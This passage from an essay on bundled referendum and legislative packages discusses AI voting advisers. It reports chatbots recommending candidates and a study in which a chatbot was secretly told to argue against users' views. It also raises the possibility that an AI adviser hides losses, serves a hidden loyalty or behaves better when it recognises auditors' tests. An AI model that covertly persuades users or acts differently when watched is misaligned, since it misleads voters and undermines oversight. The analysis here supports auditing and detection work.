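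Chatbots also tell people whom to vote for, although some developers discourage this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat who asked Claude for help with strategic voting and was advised to support Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) notes that the campaign group Ekō found four major chatbots recommending candidates in breach of Brazilian electoral law. A ban on recommendations would not stop advisers from leaving out important information, since an adviser could refuse to recommend a vote and still produce summary A.

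Atkinson and Saproza provide the best evidence that the advice can be useful. They told Google's Gemini 3 Flash what 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 election thought about taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each voter cared about each issue. Gemini then recommended a party to each voter. Atkinson and Saproza scored each recommendation by taking the distance between the voter's position and the party's on each issue, multiplying it by the issue's importance to the voter, and adding up the results.

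By this measure, just over half of the voters would have been closer to the party Gemini recommended than to the one they had chosen. About 12 percent would have been further away, and most of the rest had already voted for the recommended party. The average improvement was 43 percent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

However, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, while a simple formula based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to about 19 percent. Gemini also hardly ever recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why.

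The three issues in the study did not include courts, audits or elections, and an adviser can't consider an issue it never asks about. Suppose a voter rates the importance of the $200 payment as 4 and of independent audits as 5. An adviser that asks about both will recommend voting no, because a yes vote would give up the audits, which matter more to the voter than the payment. An adviser that asks only about the payment will recommend voting yes.

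Ordinary voting advice websites have this weakness too. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research that used data from the Swiss website Smartvote and found that seemingly small choices about the questions and scoring can substantially change the recommendations. But these websites usually publish their methods, so critics can find such choices and object to them.

### Where the slant comes from

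Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok using 1,500 fictitious voters (Al Jazeera, *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025). The authority's press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), reports that the chatbots' top choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent for one chatbot. The authority attributed this to the way chatbots work, not to deliberate bias (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

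Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, traced a similar pattern to its likely source. During Japan's 2026 election, they collected 36,300 responses by asking five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to advise invented voters. All five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing views, even though other parties held the same positions. Telling a model that the voter opposed amending the constitution raised the chance of this recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

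Miyazaki and Hall think the explanation is which sources the models could read. Major Japanese news organisations block AI systems from collecting their articles, while the Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open to everyone. The models often cited the party's pages. When Miyazaki and Hall asked models to classify websites, the models frequently mistook the party's newspaper for independent journalism.

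The same thing could easily happen with a package. The government's website would be free to read and would explain the proposal in detail, while newspapers might block AI systems. But the website might leave out the harmful part, as Russia's did at first in 2020. An adviser that relied on it could then repeat the omission without anyone at the AI company intending it.

These studies are weaker evidence about conflicts of interest, because neither the Dutch nor the Japanese test involved a proposal that clearly stood to benefit the chatbots' makers. A lack of deliberate favouritism in those tests doesn't show how an adviser would handle a proposal that did. A better test would describe the same package twice, naming the adviser's maker as the beneficiary in one version and a rival company in the other. If the adviser mentioned the harmful part less often when its own maker stood to gain,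 that would be evidence of favouritism.

Tests of a model's general political opinions may not predict how it will treat a particular proposal as an adviser. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine leading models on the official texts of real Swiss referendums, in four languages and at three levels of detail. The models looked progressive when researchers asked about general principles, but more centrist on actual votes.

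### What a persuasive adviser could do

An AI adviser could mention the harmful part and then talk people into accepting it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive AI can be. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again.

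The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied its methods, it still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

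The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader was making false claims.

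This suggests that an adviser could hide a loss without omitting it. It could mention the end of independent audits once, among three dozen true statements about how the payment would help with rent, food and childcare. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this tactic, but it would combine a high volume of information with the kind of emphasis in summary A.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But in a referendum, persuasion only has to last until the vote. Voters might regret their decision a few months later, but the audit office would already be closed.

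Velez and colleagues examined whether a chatbot could change opinions without openly arguing. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of this group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

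Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect on that question could have been zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert version had few opportunities to persuade, because it raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to discuss the economy, 40 percent of them never encountered the subject. When the covert version did raise it, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

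A person who asks an adviser about a package has already raised the subject, which removes the main obstacle to covert persuasion. In another experiment from the same study, closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to give some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The table compares the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary.

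| What the chatbot did | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Gave a favourable view of social media to people asked to discuss it | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

The slanted discussion had about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument and about half the effect of open persuasion. Part of the effect was still detectable three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but it suggests that covert slant works much better when the user wants to discuss the subject.

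How much this would matter in a referendum depends on how many people ask. In late September 2026, only about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation, according to an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. But a few conversations could be enough in a close vote. If one voter in twenty had an openly persuasive conversation, and all of them moved in the same direction by the study's 21 points, the result would shift by about 1 point.

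Neither study tested a package. Velez and colleagues asked about a monthly payment similar to the popular part of the invented package, but with no loss of oversight attached. Researchers could give one group summary A, another summary B and a third the full text with a neutral adviser, then ask participants whether the package would end independent audits and how they would vote on it.

### A duty to state losses first

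The simplest safeguard would be to require every adviser to begin with what a person would lose, roughly as summary B does for the invented package. This would prevent the most obvious omissions and help people who read only the first few lines.

However, somebody has to decide what counts as a loss. A government that wrote the package might insist that the finance ministry's reviews are as good as independent audits, and it might also control the regulator that enforces the duty. An adviser could also bury an important loss by listing it after twenty trivial ones, such as the end of printed audit reports.

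The duty also wouldn't help if the adviser failed to notice the harmful part. A clause might close the audit office by repealing section 14 of another law, without using the word "audit". Cunningham and colleagues found that telling a model to be even-handed doesn't guarantee that it will be, so a regulator would have to test what advisers write.

An AI adviser could state the loss of rights or oversight in its first sentence and still persuade people to accept it, by spending the rest of the conversation arguing that it doesn't matter.

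### Advisers from competing makers

People could also consult advisers from several companies. If one company slanted its adviser, the others would have no reason to do the same and might gain customers by exposing the slant.

Consulting several AI advisers works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of missing the harmful part. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that two advisers both miss it is 9 percent, and the chance that three all miss it is under 3 percent. If they all rely on the same misleading government website, the chance that they all miss it could stay close to 30 percent, however many a person consults. The Japanese study suggests this is a real danger, since models from three rival companies converged on the same party.

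Competing companies may also have the same interests. All of them might welcome a package that weakened AI regulation, for example. And people who use an adviser to save time are unlikely to consult several. Competition would protect them only if journalists or watchdogs compared the advisers' answers and published the results.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related concern that, even when both sides of a contest have equally good AI, the companies that supply it could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If every major adviser refused to criticise a constitutional package because the subject was too political, the package's opponents would gain little from having a choice of advisers.

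### Tests for hidden loyalties

An adviser has a hidden loyalty if it secretly favours its maker, a sponsor or a political leader over its user. Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic about detecting this, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes. They suggest that independent auditors repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political over time.

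Auditors could do this on a large scale. Suppose an adviser mentions the harmful part 90 percent of the time when its maker's rival benefits from the package, and 85 percent of the time when its maker does. About 700 answers to each version would give auditors a good chance of detecting the difference, and software could collect them quickly.

They would also need a way to recognise omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues propose changing one fact in the source while keeping the summary the same, then measuring how much the probability a language model assigns to that summary falls. If replacing "closes the audit office" with "enlarges the audit office" barely changes the probability, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. The result also depends on the summary's wording, so auditors could use the method to choose summaries for people to read, but not to prove that something was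 omitted.

A careful company could still avoid detection. It might slant the AI's answers only in the week before a particular vote, or only for users whose past conversations suggest that they need money. Auditors with new accounts would see honest answers. A capable AI system might also recognise the auditors' questions as a test and behave better during it. Access to the system's instructions and to samples of real conversations would help with both problems, though sharing the conversations would raise privacy concerns.

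Tests for secret loyalty would also miss harm that nobody intended. An adviser might fail to mention that a proposal would end independent audits because the clause was in the middle of a long document, or because the government's website left it out. To catch this, auditors would have to check directly whether people who used the adviser knew what they were giving up.

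## How harmful packages might be detected and separated

Auditors can't test whether an AI adviser mentions the harmful part of a package until somebody has found that part. Even after people find it, they may accept it to get the benefit unless they can vote on it separately. Governments have tried to deal with both problems by restricting what a single law can contain.

### Rules against mixing

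In 98 BC Rome passed the *lex Caecilia Didia*, which banned bills that mixed unrelated measures. It also required a delay between publishing a bill and voting on it, which historians put at 17 or 24 days. The delay gave voters time to notice measures they might have overlooked, and the ban let them reject a measure they disliked without also rejecting unrelated ones they wanted.

Politicians could use the ban on packages against their opponents. In 91 BC the consul Lucius Marcius Philippus persuaded the Senate to annul the laws of a tribune, Marcus Livius Drusus, for breaking the ban. Many historians think the annulment helped cause the war that followed between Rome and its Italian allies. We can't tell from this one case whether the ban made packages rarer.

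Most American states have a similar safeguard, the single-subject rule, which limits a law or ballot question to one subject. CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024) counts 43 states with some version of it. The US Constitution has no such rule, so Congress can attach riders, or unrelated provisions, to bills.

In the states, anyone affected by a law can usually ask a court to strike it down for covering more than one subject. Indiana's courts look for a "reasonable basis" for grouping the measures, while Illinois courts look for a "natural and logical connection". If a law fails, some courts strike down all of it and others remove only the part that doesn't belong. Striking down the whole law can have odd results, as when the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed a gunrunning charge because the law behind it, a broad package against gangs and drugs, covered too many subjects.

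The legal scholar Michael Gilbert found 8,787 cases involving the single-subject rule up to 2005, as he reports in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*. He read all the cases from three states and found 210 in which a court had ruled on whether the rule had been broken. Challengers won 22 percent of the time in Nevada, 14 percent in South Carolina and 7 percent in Utah. *The Single-Subject Rule* likewise reports that state courts have rejected most challenges to legislation.

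These figures don't measure how many packages the rule prevented. Challengers may lose because judges are lenient, or because legislators mostly obey the rule, so only weak cases remain. Comparing states with and without the rule would also be difficult, because six of the seven states without it are in New England and differ from the rest of the country in many other ways.

The Venice Commission's code of good practice on referendums sets a standard called "unity of content". The parts of a question must be intrinsically connected, so that voters don't have to accept or reject unrelated measures together. The commission can only give advice, so a national court has to decide whether a question breaks the standard. Switzerland's highest court applies a similar principle. It requires a connection that is more than artificial or political, but gives the authorities wide discretion over what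 to combine.

The commission's standard makes an exception for replacing a whole constitution. Uzbekistan's rewritten 2023 constitution seems to qualify, even though it combined social guarantees with longer presidential terms. A leader could therefore avoid the standard by changing more of the constitution. There seems to be no study of whether the standard has changed the result of any referendum.

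### Why nobody can define a subject

Gilbert's main criticism is that "subject" has no fixed meaning. Almost any two measures belong to the same subject if the subject is broad enough. He quotes the legal scholar Daniel Lowenstein's remark that "a subject is in the eye of the beholder". Surgery and contract law are different subjects to a surgeon, but both belong to university education. Similarly, a government can describe changes to pensions and presidential terms as constitutional reform, even though the two have little in common.

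Judges can therefore disagree about the same measure. In 2004, 78 percent of Louisiana voters approved an amendment that banned both gay marriage and civil unions. A state court struck it down within three weeks because it thought the two bans were separate subjects. The state's supreme court then reversed the decision.

The rule can also block measures that would increase oversight. Florida's supreme court stopped a ballot question that would have changed both who draws electoral districts and the standards for drawing them. Some voters might have wanted only one of those changes, but many people would consider the two together a sensible reform.

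The rule still has some effect in practice. Gilbert's later study of ballot propositions, *Does Law Matter?*, used surveys to measure how many subjects each one contained. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the most subjects than in the one with the fewest. Their political views also helped predict their votes, especially when the issue was prominent or the law was unclear. The rule therefore seems to work better against obvious mixtures than against packages whose drafters took care to make the measures look related.

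### Gilbert's test for riders

Gilbert proposes that courts stop asking whether measures are related and ask how they got into the bill. He distinguishes vote trades, in which legislators accept a measure in return for something, from riders, whose opponents get nothing in return. He thinks trades usually do more good than harm and riders usually do the opposite. His test has three steps:

1. Divide the bill into parts that can work without one another. A tax and the programme it pays for count as one part.
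2. For each part, ask whether it would win a separate vote if every legislator kept the promises they had made.
3. If a part would lose, treat it as a rider and strike down the bill.

Suppose 40 members of a 100-member legislature want measure A, 40 others want measure B, and the two groups agree to support a bill containing both. A committee then adds measure C, which only nine members want. The bill can still pass because many members would rather have all three measures than none.

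| Measure | Votes if put separately | Gilbert's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Vote trade |
| B | 80 | Vote trade |
| C, if the committee simply adds it | 9 | Rider |
| C, if a committee of nine others makes the 80 promise to support it | 89 | Vote trade |

In the last row, a committee refuses to release A and B until their supporters promise to vote for C. Gilbert counts this as a trade because the supporters got something for their votes. His test would therefore not detect a harmful C, such as a measure that ends court review, if legislators knowingly accepted it in a bargain.

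Courts can't know exactly how a separate vote would have gone. Gilbert suggests they look at whether the committee or the full legislature added the measure, whether members could propose amendments, and whether any tried to remove it. Voting records and polls would also help. Whoever challenged the law would have to produce the evidence. Legislators could protect a bill by voting unanimously against dividing it.

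Gilbert designed the test for legislatures. Voters in a referendum make no promises to each other, so his second step simplifies to asking whether the measure would pass alone.

### Five questions to ask about a package

A journalist, court or voter could ask that question along with four others:

1. **Would each measure pass alone?** If not, the package may be helping an unpopular measure to pass.
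2. **Does the benefit need the harmful part?** A new benefit may need a new tax to pay for it, but it rarely needs weaker courts.
3. **Does the publicity match what changes?** In 1795 Georgia's legislature passed an act whose title said it was for paying state troops. It handed vast areas of public land to private companies.
4. **Did someone add the harmful part late?** A late addition leaves opponents less time to find it and campaign against it.
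5. **Can people reverse each part separately?** If voters can cancel the harmful part later and keep the benefit, a mistake costs them less.

The table applies these questions to Russia's 2020 package and to the Good Friday Agreement, which Northern Ireland's voters approved in a single vote in May 1998. The agreement set up a government shared by unionists and nationalists. It also released paramilitary prisoners early, which many voters disliked.

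| Question | Russia: reset of Putin's terms | Northern Ireland: early release |
|---|---|---|
| Would it pass alone? | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Does the benefit need it? | No | Probably yes |
| Does the publicity match? | No | Yes |
| Did someone add it late? | Yes, eight weeks into the process | Negotiators settled the text six weeks before the vote |
| Can people reverse it separately? | On paper, but the president has great influence over the process | Only with difficulty |

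Checking only for measures that would fail on their own would flag Northern Ireland more strongly than Russia, which would be a false alarm. Parties linked to paramilitary groups were unlikely to support an agreement that left those groups' members in prison, so removing early release could have destroyed the benefit as well. The British government also sent the text to every household, and opponents campaigned openly against the releases.

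The most useful tests are whether the benefit depends on the disputed part and whether the publicity is honest. Russia could have raised pensions without resetting Putin's term count, and state media left the reset out of their coverage.

Timing is harder to interpret, because negotiators often settle the most difficult points last, so a late addition can be a sign of real bargaining. In Russia, though, nobody had to trade the term-limit reset for the pension clause, because Putin controlled both.

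The questions can also miss harmful packages. For example, a government might honestly announce the loss of rights or oversight at the start, when most people support it. Someone worried about power concentration would still have reason to object, but couldn't argue that the package had overridden the majority.

### A survey with four groups

A survey can show whether a measure would pass alone and how much the benefit increases its support. For example, the invented package described earlier pays every adult $200 a month and closes the national audit office. Before the vote, a pollster could randomly divide people into four groups and show each group a different proposal. The numbers in this table are invented.

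| What the group sees | Would vote yes |
|---|---|
| Payment alone | 80% |
| Closure of the audit office alone | 30% |
| Both, with the payment first | 58% |
| Both, with the closure first | 46% |

Because the pollster assigns people at random, the groups should differ only by chance before they see the proposals. With 1,000 people in each, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 4 points.

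The closure would lose with 30 percent support on its own, but the package gets 58 percent, so the payment adds 28 points. At least 28 percent of people would therefore accept the closure as part of the package but not alone. Including the closure lowers support by 22 points compared with the payment alone. A government that wanted only to make the payment would have no reason to accept that loss of support.

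Putting the closure first reduces support by 12 points, enough to defeat the package. If support fell only to 57 percent, clearer publicity would probably not change the result, and opponents would need a separate vote.

People who see the payment first may overlook the closure, or they may notice it but give it less weight. Either could explain the effect of the order. To help distinguish them, the pollster should ask everyone afterwards whether the proposal would end independent audits. If 40 percent of those who saw the payment first don't know, compared with 10 percent of those who saw the closure first, overlooking would probably explain much of the effect.

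This design avoids the main weakness of Hale's Russian experiment because it also tests each measure alone. But survey answers can differ from votes cast after a long campaign. The wording of the combined proposal should match what voters will see. If the pollster describes the closure more plainly than the government does, the survey will underestimate how many people overlook it.

Whoever wrote the package could run the same survey in secret and choose the wording that wins the most votes. The survey protects voters only if an independent pollster publishes the results while there is still time to change the proposal.

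### Software that looks for harmful clauses

A survey can test a harmful part only after someone has found it, and software could help find it in a long document. In 2019, a team of European computer scientists and lawyers described an early system called CLAUDETTE. They marked potentially unfair clauses in 50 online contracts, including arbitration and modification clauses, and used them to train the software to recognise others. CLAUDETTE found about 80 percent of the clauses the lawyers had marked, and about a fifth of its warnings were false alarms.

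Language models have improved on this. In 2025 researchers at the University of Michigan built TermLens, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to find terms on shopping websites that could cost customers money. It scored 94.6 percent on a measure that accounts for both missed terms and false alarms, and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of acceptable terms.

If a bill has 1,000 provisions and one is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent would flag about 23 harmless provisions. The warnings would still be useful to a legislator's staff, who could check two dozen provisions overnight but not a thousand, though a voter who received the same list might give up.

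Neither system looks for riders in legislation, and there seems to be no published error rate for software that does, including tools from 2026. Riders should be easy to find when their topic is out of place, as with a clause on AI in a tax bill. It would be harder in Russia's package, where the reset of Putin's terms was one constitutional amendment among many. A clause that only repeals a numbered section of another law might be the hardest to find.

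The people who write a package can also use the software that detects harmful ones, and could reword a clause until it no longer triggers a warning, as spammers do with email filters. A checker that compares the law before and after a change would be harder to fool than one that looks for suspicious wording.

### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025 the US Congress removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the Republican budget bill that Jones and Christakis had questioned. The bill had combined the ban with tax and spending measures. Supporters of the ban wanted to spare companies from following different rules in every state. But Congress had no comprehensive AI law to replace the state ones, so the ban would have reduced public oversight of AI companies.

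The House of Representatives passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 in May, the Latin Times reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted yes. She later said she had not known about the ban, which was on pages 278 and 279, and would have voted no if she had, according to a post reproduced by the Washington Examiner. She told a hearing that she thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security", MeriTalk reported.

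If Greene had voted no and no other votes had changed, the bill would have failed by one vote. Party leaders might have found another supporter or removed the ban, so her account doesn't prove that the ban passed only because people overlooked it.

*After Muscling Their Bill Through House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* reports that the final text reached the floor at 10:40 p.m., about eight hours before the vote. Legislators would have had to read two pages a minute all night to finish its more than 1,000 pages. But a House committee had published the AI clause about eleven days before the vote, so they could have learned of it earlier. Rome's required delay, even by the shorter estimate, would have given them almost another week.

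The bill then went to the Senate, where the Byrd rule limits budget bills of this kind to spending and revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025) explains that senators tried to comply by linking the ban to a $42.45 billion programme for broadband internet. States would risk losing money if they enforced their AI laws, so the ban became a package for them too.

The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted the ban after the committee narrowed its link to funding. Reason and Insurance Journal (2025) both report that the condition then applied to $500 million in new money. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, said the revised wording still put all $42 billion at risk. Either way, a rule against mixing subjects failed to exclude the ban because the ban's supporters could attach money to it.

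Opponents of the ban on state AI regulation had more success by drawing attention to it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that they included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and legislators from all 50 states. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* describes an appeal from parents whose children had died after online harm. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate version, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. Their deal collapsed during the final round of amendments.

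On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Insurance Journal names Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, as the one senator who voted to keep it. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Some senators probably switched once it was clear that the ban would lose.

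The rest of the bill became law three days later, which is unusually clear evidence that the popular parts did not need the harmful one. The Senate could separate them because it allowed a vote on an amendment that dealt only with the ban, but voters in a referendum can't propose such an amendment.

### Later attempts, from 2025 to 2026

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were seeking support for new wording after the ban was removed from one bill. They considered adding the new wording to the annual defence bill, which passed without it.

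In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order created a task force to challenge the laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also denied some broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". No legislator voted on this condition, and the Senate had removed a similar one five months earlier.

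In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a new package as a draft law. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says it would also require leading AI companies to be audited twice a year, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that it would extend a law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

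This draft is harder to judge than the 2025 ban, because it would replace some of the oversight it removed. Congress could require the audits without freezing state laws, so the benefit does not strictly depend on the loss. But some legislators might support audits only in return for a freeze, which would make the draft an ordinary compromise. The cybersecurity law does not obviously require either the audits or the freeze.

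Obernolte and Trahan also have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stronger protections. People could then have the national rules without giving up better state ones, although someone would have to decide which state laws were stronger.

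By the end of November 2026, none of these attempts to override state AI laws had become a statute, but state oversight had still weakened in at least one place. Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but supporters of a harmful provision can still get some of what they want in other ways after it is removed from a package.

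### When splitting a package makes things worse

A reformer might try to fix a package by splitting it into two bills, one with the measures that most people support and one with the rest. Jones and colleagues show that this can give exactly the wrong result. In their example, 13 voters consider 21 measures, 11 of which have majority support.

| | Likes among the 11 popular measures | Likes among the 10 unpopular measures |
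|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | 11 each | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Voters 4 to 13 | 5 each | 6 each |
| Supporters of each measure | 7 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Vote on the bill | Fails 2–11 | Passes 10–3 |

Each measure in the popular bill has seven supporters, but voters 1 and 2 are always among them. Every other voter likes only five of the bill's eleven measures, so they vote against it. The unpopular bill passes because ten voters each like six of its ten measures.

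The original package would have passed 12–1, since every voter except voter 3 likes 11 of the 21 measures. The group would have got all 21 measures, 11 of them popular, but after the split it gets only the 10 unpopular ones. Formulas in the same paper imply that neither vote could be more misleading with these numbers of voters and measures.

Splitting can also rescue a package that people have rejected. In another example from Jones and colleagues, seven voters reject a package of 15 measures by 6–1. Three voters like the first seven measures and dislike the other eight, three mostly have the opposite preferences, and one likes everything. When the package is split into those two groups, each passes 4–3, with the voter who likes everything deciding both votes. An agenda setter who lost the first vote could therefore propose the split as a concession to critics.

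Jones and colleagues designed these examples to be extreme. In their simulations with random opinions, splitting a package in two at random reversed the whole result about 3 to 9 percent of the time. Random splits improve results on average. The danger comes mainly from letting someone with an interest in the outcome decide where to divide the package.

Voting on all 21 measures separately would solve the problem in the first example, because the 11 popular ones would each pass 7–6 and the others would each fail 6–7. But nobody would want to vote separately on all 206 changes in Russia's package, and some measures make sense only together. A more practical rule would require a separate vote on each measure that reduces rights or oversight. The majority could then decide those measures directly, however the government combined the others. As with the duty on AI advisers to state losses, an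 independent body would need to decide which measures reduce rights or oversight.

### Replacing a package with a sequence

A ruler who can't combine measures can propose them one after another. For example, voters might approve a monthly payment one year and give the finance minister power to renew it annually. The next year, once many families depend on the money, the government asks voters to close the audit office. The minister warns that the payment might not be renewed if they vote no.

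Voters now face much the same pressure as they would in a package, because they have the payment by default and the minister can withdraw it. One protection would be to write the payment into law so that the minister could not withdraw it. A court that enforced only a rule against mixing subjects would allow both ballots, because each covers only one subject.
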